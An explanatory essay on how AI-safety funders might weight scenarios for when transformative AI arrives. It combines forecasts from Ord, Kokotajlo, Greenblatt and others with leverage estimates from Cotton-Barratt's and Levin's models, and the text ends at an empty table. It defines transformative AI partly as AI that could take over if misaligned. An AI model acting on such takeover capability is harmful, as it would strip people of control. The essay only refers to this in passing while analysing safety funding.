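# Weighting AI arrival scenarios by how much safety money can achieve in each

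## What it means to weight arrival dates by leverage

Some philanthropists try to make the development of advanced artificial intelligence go well by funding technical research into keeping AI systems under control, work on law and policy, training for new researchers and campaigns to warn the public. None of them knows when the AI they are preparing for will arrive, and the value of a grant can depend heavily on the date. Funding people who advise governments this year could matter a great deal if the AI arrives in 2027 but have little effect if it arrives in 2060. A new university department would be close to useless by 2027, but if the AI arrives in 2060, it might turn out to be the best thing anyone funded.

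*Transformative AI* is AI powerful enough to change civilisation. For example, it could double the pace of science, or be able to take over if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend). An *arrival scenario* is a possible future in which transformative AI arrives in a particular period, such as before 2030 or during the 2040s.

A funder choosing which scenarios to prepare for needs to estimate both how likely each one is and how much good a dollar would do if it happened. An unlikely scenario can deserve more money than a likely one if the money would do much more good there. For example, a town that floods one year in fifty buys sandbags for that year, even though they are useless in the other forty-nine. People often consider only the probability, going straight from "AI will probably arrive in the 2030s" to "so we should prepare for the 2030s".

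### Leverage

*Leverage* is the expected good done by one more unit of money or work, given that AI arrives at a stated time. Economists call the value of the next unit its *marginal value*, and it can be far from the average. For example, if the first ten people to study a danger find all the obvious fixes, the ten-thousandth may add almost nothing, even if the field as a whole has been worth its cost.

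Leverage depends partly on *neglectedness*, which is how little work others will have done on a problem by the time a solution is needed. It also depends on *tractability*, which is how far a given amount of extra work would reduce the problem. A problem may be neglected because nobody can think of anything useful to do about it, in which case an extra dollar achieves little. Finally, leverage depends on how much better the world is if AI's arrival goes well than if it goes badly.

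In its simplest form,

L(i) = V(i) × s(i)

where L(i) is the leverage in scenario i, V(i) is the value of success in that scenario, and s(i) is the amount by which one more dollar raises the probability of success. Neglectedness and tractability both act through s(i). Suppose another million dollars would raise the chance of a good outcome by 3 in 100,000 if AI arrives early and by 1 in 100,000 if it arrives later. If success is worth the same at both dates, leverage is three times as high in the early scenario. If success is worth three times as much in the later one, the advantage disappears. (Money can also make a good outcome better, which this version leaves out.)

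A scenario includes an arrival date and the length of *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If takeoff lasts three months, nearly everything a funder can achieve has to happen beforehand. If it lasts five years, some of the most useful spending may come during it, when the systems that need controlling exist and researchers can run experiments on them.

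### The weights

To combine the two numbers, multiply each scenario's probability by its leverage, then rescale so that the results sum to 100%:

weight of scenario i = p(i) × L(i) ÷ the sum of p(j) × L(j) over all scenarios j

The result is a *leverage-weighted distribution*. Levin calculated one for four arrival periods in the newsletter Multiplier, but two periods are enough to show how it works. Suppose a funder gives early arrival a 30% chance and later arrival a 70% chance, and thinks a dollar does three times as much good in the early scenario.

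| Scenario | Probability | Leverage | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30% | 3 | 0.9 | 56% |
| Later | 70% | 1 | 0.7 | 44% |

The early scenario is less than half as likely but still gets the larger weight. Only the ratio of the leverages matters, so leverages of 300 and 100 would give the same answer, and the funder doesn't need to estimate how much good a dollar does in absolute terms. The break-even ratio is 7 to 3, or about 2.3, below which the later scenario gets the larger weight.

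Leverage weights can reverse a choice between grants even when the funder's beliefs about when AI will arrive stay the same. For example, one grant might pay for policy staff now. If AI arrives early, the grant does as much good as a typical dollar would in that scenario. If AI arrives later, it does only 60% as much, because much of the work is out of date. A second grant might set up a doctoral programme, which achieves nothing in the early scenario and 150% of what a typical dollar would in the later one. The doctoral programme scores higher when the scenarios are weighted by raw probability (1.05 to 0.72), but the policy staff score higher when they are weighted by leverage (0.83 to 0.66).

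### What the weights leave open

The funder in the example still thinks early arrival has a 30% chance. The 56% weight combines that probability with leverage. It is easy to mistake the weight for a forecast because the arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, with leverage in place of the evidence. But the funder has learned nothing new about when AI will arrive. Someone who took the 56% for a probability and weighted it by leverage again would count leverage twice and end up at 79%.

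The right weights also depend on who is using them. A foundation can invest its money, wait, and switch causes quickly. A researcher can't save a year of work for later, though she does gain skill and seniority over time. If AI arrives soon, the scarce resource may be people who already know the field. In that case, one more such person has very high leverage, and one more dollar has rather little because there is nobody left to hire. So a ratio of 3 to 1 estimated for careers may be badly wrong for grants. The weights also depend on the kind of project. Work inside an AI company can produce results within months, while an international agreement may need many steps that have to happen in sequence, however much money is available.

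The weights also apply only to the next dollar, so 56% and 44% are not instructions for splitting a budget. Suppose one grant helps only in the early scenario and another only in the later one, and each does as much good in its scenario as a typical dollar. All of the next dollar should then go to the early grant, since 0.9 is greater than 0.7. As more money follows, *diminishing returns* set in, meaning each further dollar achieves less than the one before. Once early leverage has fallen from 3 to about 2.3, the two grants are equally good. How many dollars that takes depends on how steeply returns fall, which the weights don't measure.

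### How far apart the forecasts are

The probabilities would be the easy half of the calculation if forecasters agreed. They don't, and they are often dating different events.

In early 2026, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, meaning he thought it as likely as not to arrive by then. His 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years. He defined transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and would be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

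Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is probably the best-known advocate of early dates, had a median of 2030 at about the same time. His forecast was for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and his 80% interval extended past 2050. The two men's medians are eight years apart, but their distributions overlap for decades.

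Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, forecasts a narrower milestone, the full automation of AI research and development, when AI systems can do all the work of building better AI. Levin's essay gives Greenblatt's estimates as a 25% chance by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031. Not long before, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), Greenblatt had raised his chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%, and called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable".

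Even people who share a model can disagree widely. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. They define this as AI that programs so well that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for code. In August, their median dates were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, who also gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

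Those August dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A funder can't use them in the formula unadjusted, because p(i) has to include futures in which governments or companies slow development. Including those futures moves some probability to later dates. Deciding how much to move requires a political judgement that these forecasts don't include.

In November 2026, many of the dates moved. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had spent three months investigating Anthropic, a leading AI company. It concluded that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because AI was now doing so much of the research. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence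 that METR found most informative.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a doubling in the rate of AI progress at one company might be grounds for redrawing a forecast. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) An AI's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of the algorithms. If computing power grows at its old pace, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double the overall rate. Better algorithms depend on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments, so in a simple model labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which brings her rough estimate to ten times. If gains like that compound, the naive extrapolation puts superintelligence (AI far beyond human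 ability) within a year.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. That is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also puts the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%, but they wrote in a hurry and warn of possible modelling errors. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has also shortened his forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said it was at least the better part of a decade away. Paul Christiano,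 head of the Alignment Research Center, gives a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will arrive within a year, absent any slowdown, in an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*.

Not everyone went as far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the shift is in the right direction but puts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. A single arrival date tends to blur these two claims. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts the second, which is about takeoff. In the late-November conversation that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*,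 Erdil gave about a 20% chance to AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo put the same pre-2029 chance above 50%. The figures from Ord and Greenblatt predate all this.

Suppose 2029 is the cut-off for early arrival, with 20% standing for Erdil's probability and 50% for Kokotajlo's. If leverage is 3 to 1 in favour of early arrival, the early scenario gets a weight of 43% using Erdil's probability and 75% using Kokotajlo's. If leverage is instead 1 to 3, those weights fall to 8% and 25%. A funder who had settled the argument about dates but had no idea which way leverage ran would still not know how much weight to give the early scenario when allocating money.

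People take broadly three positions on leverage. Some give more weight to early arrival, because risk may be higher then and few others are working on it. Others give more weight to later arrival, because money has time to grow and people have time to build things with it. A third group would spread spending across dates. The three groups disagree about whether riskier scenarios offer more room for improvement, how much money anyone can put to use before an early arrival, and what success would be worth at each date. The first two questions concern s(i), the difference a dollar makes to the odds of success, and the third concerns V(i).

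## The case for favouring early arrival

If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the people working on its risks today will have done a large share of all the work finished in time. If it arrives in 2050, their work will be a small part of a much bigger effort, mostly by people who haven't started yet. When returns diminish, adding to the smaller effort does more good. This argument doesn't depend on early arrival being likely.

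In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned this into a model. Almost everyone around him thought AI was much more likely to come later than soon, and he asked whether some safety work should aim at early arrival anyway.

### Returns on a problem of unknown difficulty

The size of the early advantage depends on how fast returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt addressed this in an earlier essay about problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to the nearest factor of ten. One example is writing down a precise description of human values. Giving every child a laptop would be hard too, but someone could estimate the cost fairly well.

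He treats such a problem as having a fixed difficulty, D. Spending D units of work solves it completely, and spending less achieves nothing. Since nobody knows D, a funder has to spread probability over many possible values. His rough test for this kind of ignorance is that no tenfold range of difficulty, from X to 10X, should hold more than 30% of the probability. A simple way to model it is to give every doubling of difficulty the same probability. If the plausible values run from x to y, the chance that a total effort of z is enough is

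P(z) = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

and one more unit of work raises that chance by

1 ÷ (z × ln(y/x)).

The logarithm in the second formula is a constant, so the value of one more unit of effort is proportional to 1/z. If total effort is ten times as large, the next unit is worth a tenth as much.

For example, making AI safe might take anything from 100 to 1 million researcher-years, with each tenfold increase in effort adding 25 percentage points to the chance of success. If AI arrives after 1,000 researcher-years of work, there is a 25% chance that the problem has been solved, and one more researcher-year would have raised that chance by about 1 in 9,200. If AI arrives after 10,000 researcher-years, the chance is 50%, but one more would have raised it by only about 1 in 92,000, a tenth as much.

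The rule holds only between x and y, and it can fail for real problems at either end. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a problem that includes a long, predictable job nobody can skip. If that job takes 1,000 units of effort and the total in the early scenario will be only 800, one more unit achieves nothing there. An international inspection system might be like this, since it catches nobody until there are agreements, equipment and trained inspectors. At the other end, people may know a slow method that is certain to work but takes 100,000 units. Effort that brings the total up to that point is then very valuable, and the total is more likely to get close to it in the later scenario. So the case for early arrival is strongest for open research questions, where a few good people might find an answer quickly, and weaker for anything that needs a large minimum amount of effort.

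### The first model

Cotton-Barratt distinguished two problems. In S, the "soon" problem, AI of roughly human level arrives within 20 years (by about 2035). In L, the "later" problem, it arrives in 20 to 70 years (between about 2035 and 2085). He left out arrival after that because current work would probably matter less.

The value of one more unit of work on a problem is the probability of facing the problem multiplied by the chance that the extra unit solves it:

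v(S) = p(S) × m(S), and v(L) = p(L) × m(L)

The logarithmic rule supplies m. If r is all the work a problem will have received by the time people need the answer, then m is proportional to 1/r. Today's work may also turn out to be partly beside the point, because people are guessing at what the AI will be like. Cotton-Barratt therefore multiplies by n, the relevance of work done now compared with work done when AI has nearly arrived. So m is proportional to n/r, and dividing one problem by the other gives

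v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

The ratio for r is inverted because more total work means less value per unit. If success is worth the same at both dates, multiplying the ratios for n and r gives the leverage of the early scenario relative to the later one.

To fill in the numbers, he asked researchers at his own institute.

| Ratio | Who estimated it | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
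| p(S)/p(L), probability | 8 people, after a discussion | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| n(S)/n(L), relevance of today's work | 5 people, without discussion | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| r(L)/r(S), total work | 5 people, without discussion | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |

The medians multiply to about 3.3, so under the model a unit of work aimed at early arrival is worth about three times as much as one aimed at later arrival, even though the researchers typically thought early arrival less than a quarter as likely.

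This is a small amount of evidence from one building. If the probability ratio stays at 0.22 and the other two quantities take their lowest values, the answer is 0.15, which favours later arrival by more than six to one. With their highest values, it is about 20. These extremes exaggerate the disagreement a little, because each combines the most lopsided answers to two questions. Of the 25 ways to pair an estimate of n with an estimate of r(L)/r(S), 19 favour early arrival. Five of the six exceptions use the lowest estimate of r(L)/r(S), which came from the person who thought the later problem would get only 1.4 times as much work. When that ratio is ten or more, every estimate of n favours early arrival.

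The result depends just as much on the shape of the returns. If the value of another unit of work falls with the square root of total effort, ten times as much work cuts it by a factor of only 3.2. The medians then give 1.04, which is effectively a tie. Cotton-Barratt warned that the logarithmic assumption "was doing quite a bit of work". He also assumed, though he didn't believe it, that today's work has no effect on how much others do later. A second model, which lets work attract more work, modestly favours the later problem. He concluded that the two problems were of broadly similar value, with weak support for doing more on the early one.

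### The window has moved

Many forecasters' medians now fall before 2035. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses deliberately conservative assumptions, and its median date for AI doing over 99% of AI research and development is still late 2032. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody slows AI development. Ord's median is 2038, only three years outside the window.

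Someone who thinks arrival before and after 2035 equally likely has a probability ratio of 1, where the 2015 group had 0.22. If the other medians stay the same, the model's answer rises from 3.3 to 15. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, the group behind Lifland's forecasts, gave an 80% chance that an Automated Coder would exist by January 2035. An 80% chance makes the probability ratio at least 4 and the answer at least 60. (An Automated Coder is an easier milestone than human-level AI, and Halstead's forecast assumes that nobody slows development, so 4 is probably too high here.)

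But 60 would be a poor basis for a decision now. The estimates of n and r are as old as the estimate of p, and people have done a great deal of work on AI safety since 2015, which raises r(S). The choice has also changed, because a funder in December 2026 wants to know whether to favour arrival in 2028 over 2034, and both are "soon" by Cotton-Barratt's definition. He called his cut-off somewhat arbitrary and invited readers to move it.

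With the cut-off at the start of 2029, the probability ratio falls again. Erdil's 20% chance of arrival by then gives 0.25, almost the ratio the institute's researchers gave for a 20-year window. Kokotajlo's probability is now above 50%, so his ratio is above 1. The ratio for r also shrinks, because the dates are closer together. If cumulative work on the problem grows by 20% a year, arrival in 2036 would follow 4.3 times as much work as arrival in 2028. With Erdil's probability and the old median for n, the comparison still favours early arrival, by 1.6 to 1. But if later arrival mostly means 2031, it would follow only 1.7 times as much work, and the ratio falls to about 0.65 to 1, which favours later arrival. With Kokotajlo's probability, the comparison favours early arrival in both cases.

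### Greenblatt's arguments

Greenblatt restated the case in a 2026 reply to Ord's essay about planning for a wide range of dates. He agreed with much of the essay but thought most people in the field should concentrate on early arrival. One of his reasons was that early scenarios have more leverage, because they are neglected, easier to aim at and riskier.

Neglect is the plain word for Cotton-Barratt's r. If AI takes longer to arrive, world leaders and many others will probably start to pay attention, and projects already under way will have time to produce results, so some of the problem may get solved without the funder. People can also wait until 2029 to start preparing for a 2036 arrival, but by then it would be too late to prepare for one in 2028.

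Cotton-Barratt suggested that early scenarios might stay neglected because people hate looking silly. Someone might sensibly give early arrival a 1% chance and work on it for twenty years. If AI then doesn't arrive early, it will probably look in hindsight as if the chance had always been zero and the work was a waste. He also thought people like problems that are close and concrete, but guessed that embarrassment was the stronger influence. That guess may be out of date, because prominent forecasters now publicly forecast arrival in 2027, and a young researcher in the field may find it more awkward to work on scenarios in which AI arrives in 2045.

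Neglect may not fall steadily with time, either. In an online discussion that Kokotajlo started in 2020, someone suggested that very late scenarios could be neglected too. After an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and interest, people might have stopped thinking about AI, and the public might have dismissed those who had warned about it as doomsayers. The scenarios in the middle would then be the crowded ones.

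Even a small chance that the field collapses matters a lot in Cotton-Barratt's model, because the relevant average is of 1/r rather than r, where r is the ratio of work on the later problem to work on the early one. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the later problem gets ten times as much work as the early one, and a 10% chance that the field collapses and both get the same amount. The average of 1/r is then 0.19, compared with 0.1 without the risk of collapse. The effective ratio falls from 10 to 5.3, and the early advantage falls from 3.3 to 1.7.

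The neglect of a very late scenario probably depends on why AI took so long. At the pace of late 2026, arrival after 2050 would mean something had stopped progress. If investors had lost faith, researchers would drift away and the 2020 suggestion would look right. If governments had agreed to a long halt, they would have been taking the danger seriously for decades, and the field might be enormous. Work focused on early arrival could also contribute to a collapse. Cotton-Barratt worried that if such work became too large and seemed too confident, the field would look foolish when AI failed to arrive on schedule. It would then be harder to get attention for later arrival. He thought people could guard against this.

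Greenblatt argues that safety work is easier to aim if AI arrives early, because less will have changed. If AI arrives by the end of 2028, one of a handful of well-known companies will probably build it, using methods similar to today's. Researchers can therefore test safety techniques on close relatives of the system that matters. This is much harder when AI is ten years away. In 2016, nobody preparing for the AI of 2026 could have studied the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, which researchers first published in 2017. Predictability is most of what n measures, so a funder who has already used a ratio of 1.5 for relevance shouldn't add a separate bonus for it.

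He adds that people think better about things that are near. Someone preparing for 2028 has to say which company, which model and which official, while plans for 2045 can stay general. The claim is plausible, but he presents it mainly as an expectation based on the psychology of bias.

Greenblatt thinks that early arrival is more dangerous and that most kinds of work achieve more in dangerous worlds. He says the second claim depends on his views about how high the risk is and which work is best. A world could also be so dangerous that no funded work would make a difference.

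### Levin's distribution

Trevor Levin's *Timelines to what?* (2026), published in the newsletter of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, puts numbers on this. Levin starts from "decision importance", meaning how the decisions that matter most for AI's effect on the future are spread over time, rather than from the probability that AI arrives in each period. Some of these decisions come before transformative AI and others after it, when people decide what to do with it.

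In conversation, Greenblatt endorsed rough figures for four periods. Levin then weighted them by leverage.

| Period | Decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 0.450 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 0.250 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 0.200 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 0.133 | 13% |

The period before 2029 goes from the smallest share to the largest, and the period after 2036 goes from the largest to the smallest.

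Levin applies this to a prospective student deciding whether to take a master's degree in public policy in 2027 and 2028. The degree would make her 40% more effective each year afterwards until the end of 2036, when it would stop mattering. On decision importance alone, she would lose a period worth 15 points and gain 40% of the next two periods' 45 points, or 18 points, so she should take the degree. With leverage included, she would lose 44 points and gain about 17, so she should start work now. In this example, any early multiplier above 1.2 reverses the decision. A funder choosing between scholarships and salaries for people who are ready to start faces a similar calculation.

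The multipliers have a weak basis. Levin got them by "crudely repurposing" the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024, and he warns that they may be totally wrong. He thinks the arguments for bigger and smaller ratios are about equally good. Staff also answered the survey when the end of 2028 was more than four years away, and it is now about two years away. The shorter time raises the value of help because anyone else has less time to get involved, but lowers it because there is less time to hire people and finish anything.

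Other multipliers give quite different answers. The table keeps Greenblatt's 15/25/20/40 and changes only the leverage.

| Multipliers, earliest period first | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| 1.5, 1, 1, 2/3 | 24% | 27% | 21% | 28% |
| 2, 1, 1, 1/2 | 32% | 26% | 21% | 21% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1/3 (Levin) | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
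| 5, 1, 1, 1/5 | 59% | 20% | 16% | 6% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 35% | 19% | 15% | 31% |
| 1, 2, 2, 1 | 10% | 34% | 28% | 28% |

The row with multipliers of 3, 1, 1 and 1 is for someone who accepts the early bonus but suspects that very late scenarios are neglected too. The bottom row is for a funder who thinks money is hard to spend well before 2029. With Levin's other multipliers fixed, the earliest period has the largest weight as long as its multiplier is above about 1.7, so his figure could be a fair amount too high without changing which period comes first. The earliest period needs a multiplier of about 3.9 to get more than half the total weight.

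Greenblatt's figures also predate METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic is moving. If that assessment shifted 15 points of importance from after 2036 to before 2029, applying Levin's multipliers would give a split of 63/17/14/6.

### Does decision importance already include leverage?

Levin means the two columns to measure different things. Importance is how much depends on the decisions made in a period, and leverage is how much one person's work can change those decisions. In practice the two are hard to separate, because most people might not consider a decision important if nobody could influence it. If Greenblatt was partly thinking about which periods are easiest to influence, then multiplying by 3 counts some of the early advantage twice.

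There is some evidence that he had not already included a bonus for early arrival in his figures. He puts a 25% chance on full automation of AI research by September 2028 but only 15% of decision importance before 2029. Half the importance comes after roughly the end of 2034, more than three years after his median date for automation. If he had included a bonus, his figures would probably have favoured earlier dates. Correcting for one could still matter. If his figures already contain half of the effect, leaving a multiplier of about 1.7 for the earliest period and about 0.6 for the last, the weights become roughly 28/27/21/25 and the earliest period's lead nearly disappears.

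A more awkward problem is that the importance figures are for calendar periods, while the multipliers are for arrival scenarios. The arguments for a multiplier of 3 are about scenarios where AI arrives early and few people are ready for it. If AI arrived in 2028, governments might spend 2030 deciding who controls it. Those decisions would be just as neglected, but Levin's method gives them a multiplier of 1 because of their date. It gives a multiplier of 3 to a decision in 2028 about AI that won't arrive until 2035. Fixing this would mean estimating the importance of decisions separately for each arrival date, which nobody has done. So the 44% roughly measures the importance of work done in the next two years, which isn't quite the same as the weight to put on AI arriving in that time.

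Levin doesn't say that everyone should drop their long-term plans. He isn't sure that the way the field now divides its effort is far from what his weights imply. If it is already close, the early scenarios are less neglected than he assumes in his argument.

### Access to the companies

Many people in the AI safety community work at the leading AI companies or collaborate with them. If one of those companies builds transformative AI soon, it is more likely to adopt a new safety technique that the community has developed and to listen to unusual concerns such as the welfare of digital minds. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) makes this argument, although Forethought is sceptical of the general case for favouring early arrival.

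Forethought expects this influence to shrink. If full automation of AI research comes by the end of 2027, transformative AI will very likely come from a current American front-runner. By 2035, other companies or a government project may have taken the lead, and China has a substantial chance of being ahead. By 2045, Forethought thinks China and the United States are about equally likely to be ahead. Officials running a secret national project would be harder to reach than the head of an AI company, even for people who had spent years building political connections, and those running a Chinese project would be harder still to reach. Kokotajlo's 2020 discussion included much the same argument, including the worry that a less sympathetic company or a national government might take over.

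It is unclear how much this access is worth. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the industry. Others had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe. People with these views clearly work inside the company, yet the race has continued.

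Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says good intentions might not be enough, because competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety to avoid the severe consequences of falling behind. Many of the safety researchers he knows feel trapped, because less careful people will replace them if they stop, but carrying on may mean taking part in something terrible.

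Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, went further in October. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he grants that insiders have access to vastly more information and resources than the public. But he argues that their safety work isn't slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship, and he wants safety-minded staff to leave. If many did, that access would shrink well before 2035.

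Bengio and Benton mostly discuss whether insiders can get a company to slow down. It's much easier to get a company to adopt a monitoring tool that costs little and delays nothing, and access could be very useful for that even if their complaints are right. Safety researchers might also have even less influence in later scenarios, which is the comparison that matters for leverage. So access still counts in favour of early arrival, but more for cheap technical fixes than for anything that would make a company lose its lead.

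A funder can also get some influence from outside the AI companies. Benton, who left to join METR, thinks the public won't demand restraint while only the companies can see how fast AI is improving, and he wants independent assessment to change that.

Political access raises a similar difficulty. If AI arrives before 2029, the current American administration will probably make most of the important decisions, so a funder knows whom to persuade, but this helps only if those officials are open to persuasion. Bengio doubts that governments will regulate enough in time, even though the companies are asking for regulation, and Benton says that political will is what is missing. A funder who agrees might have more success with an unknown future president than with a current one who has already made up his mind.

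## The case for favouring later arrival

Safety work funded now can lead to much more work if transformative AI arrives later. A researcher whose training is funded today will barely have started by 2028, but by 2045 her students may be running research groups of their own. Each unit of work would count for less in a much larger field, but one unit started now may have led to a hundred by then, which could make up for the difference.

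### Ord's five effects

Toby Ord described how this happens in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research and policy group. He was writing about labour rather than money, and about all risks to humanity's survival, but most of his reasoning applies to grants too. He named five ways that the value of an hour of work depends on when someone does it.

One reason to wait is that people can see more clearly which safety work is needed when AI's arrival is closer. Someone who starts early might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learn that the danger lay in some other part of AI, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more.

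The other four favour starting now. *Course setting* means noticing that a field is heading the wrong way and redirecting it, for example when it is training specialists but needs generalists. A correction in the first year prevents more wasted work than the same correction in the tenth. *Self-improvement* covers lasting gains that need little upkeep, such as a degree, political influence or a better-run organisation. The earlier someone makes these gains, the longer they can use them.

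*Growth* means using labour or money now to get more of it later. Ord expected ordinary investments to return a few percent a year after inflation, enough to buy twice as much labour in two or three decades. A cause can grow at double-digit rates through recruitment until the most receptive people have joined, and he thought one early hour of recruiting could well lead to a hundred hours of labour later. *Serial depth* applies when each stage has to wait for the one before, as with the storeys of a skyscraper. Ord was least sure of this effect, because the business examples he knew suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

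He thought it quite plausible that specific research done now was worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, and that work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. If both guesses are relative to later research, recruiting people now is worth a hundred times as much as researching now. These were rough guesses, and he hoped someone would build quantitative models.

Ord advised spending the next decade mostly on growth, skills and direction, and leaving most of the direct research until later, which depends on AI arriving late enough for that research to be done. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040, or by 2050 among the most prominent researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. His own median is now 2038. Over the twelve years until then, a fund earning 3% a year would grow by about 40%, while a movement growing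 at 15% a year would become more than five times as large. So growth still has time to work under Ord's median, but mostly by adding people rather than by investing money cautiously.

In 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum returned Ord's essay to its front page and asked whether people had spent the decade since well. One reader replied that the movement had repeatedly drained talent and money from projects that were growing well. This is only one person's impression, but it describes the sort of mistake Ord warned about.

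### When work attracts more work

Cotton-Barratt's first model, which favoured early arrival by about 3.3 to 1, assumed that today's work has no effect on how much others do. His second model assumes the other extreme, that the work on each problem grows exponentially and all of the growth comes from work already done. If someone raises the total so far by 1%, the total stays 1% higher from then on.

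Let h be the work people have done on a problem up to now, and suppose the total will have grown by a factor G when AI arrives. Without the extra unit it will be G × h, and with it G × (h + 1). Under logarithmic returns, the extra unit therefore raises the chance of success by an amount proportional to

ln(G × (h + 1)) − ln(G × h) = ln(1 + 1/h) ≈ 1/h

when h is large. G cancels out. A field that grows a thousandfold before AI arrives dilutes the extra unit a thousandfold, but the unit has also grown a thousandfold. The arrival date therefore stops mattering except through its probability, and

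v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66

S is again the "soon" problem and L the "later" one. The 0.22 is the probability ratio from the first model. The 3 is the median of five estimates from the same institute of how much more work people had already done on the later problem. A unit of work on later arrival is now worth about one and a half times as much as one on early arrival.

Changing one assumption reverses the result because it changes which total of work counts. In the first model, the later problem would end up with ten times as much work as the early one, while a unit added today would still be a single unit. In the second, only the threefold difference in past work counts. The first model's relevance ratio also drops out, so the early scenario's leverage falls from 15 times that of the later one to 3 times.

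Three to one is still an advantage for early arrival. The later problem ranks higher only because the researchers thought it about four and a half times as likely. The second model therefore gives a reason to have worked on later arrival in 2015, but doesn't imply that a dollar does more good if AI arrives later.

Even the 0.66 is sensitive to its inputs. The five estimates of past work were 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5 and 10, and the two highest would reverse the answer. Newer forecasts would also reverse it. If arrival before and after 2035 are equally likely, the model gives early arrival three times the weight of later arrival. If the cut-off is the start of 2029 instead, past work on the two problems is mostly the same work, so the ratio for h should be close to 1. Leverage is then about equal, and a funder can weight the scenarios by probability alone. Later arrival gets four times the weight under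 Erdil's 20% chance of arrival by then, but early arrival gets more weight under Kokotajlo's probability.

Cotton-Barratt thought two of his assumptions were probably unrealistic and that both favoured the later problem. One was that growth comes from earlier work, although some of it surely comes from AI itself, since an alarming new system can attract more people than any grant. The other was that growth never levels off. He also assumed that work on one problem doesn't help with the other, and was unsure which problem this favoured.

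He concluded that work on later arrival is useful mainly for the attention and further work it attracts, so people should design it to attract both. For later-arrival scenarios, a textbook could be a good investment, but a sound technical result would be a poor one if nobody built on it.

### When saved money gains

A funder can also save the money. Giving much later, perhaps after a century of investment, is called *patient philanthropy*. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (Bouchard, 2025) credits the idea to the economics researcher Philip Trammell. AI funders usually think in years, but the same calculation applies to them.

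With logarithmic returns, the value of one more dollar is inversely proportional to the total that everyone will have spent. So for later arrival to have more leverage than early arrival, a saved dollar has to grow faster than everyone else's total. If the dollar grows at a rate g and the total at a rate f, then after T years the saved dollar does

((1 + g) ÷ (1 + f))^T

times as much good as a dollar spent now would do if AI arrived now.

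A dollar saved at 8% a year doubles in nine years. If total spending grows 25% a year, it becomes about 7.5 times as large over the same period. The saved dollar therefore does 2 ÷ 7.5, or about 0.27, times as much good as a dollar spent now. The next table compares saving with two other uses of the dollar, assuming AI arrives in nine years.

| Use of one dollar now | Dollars' worth of work after nine years | Good done, if a dollar of research for immediate arrival does 1 |
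|---|---|---|
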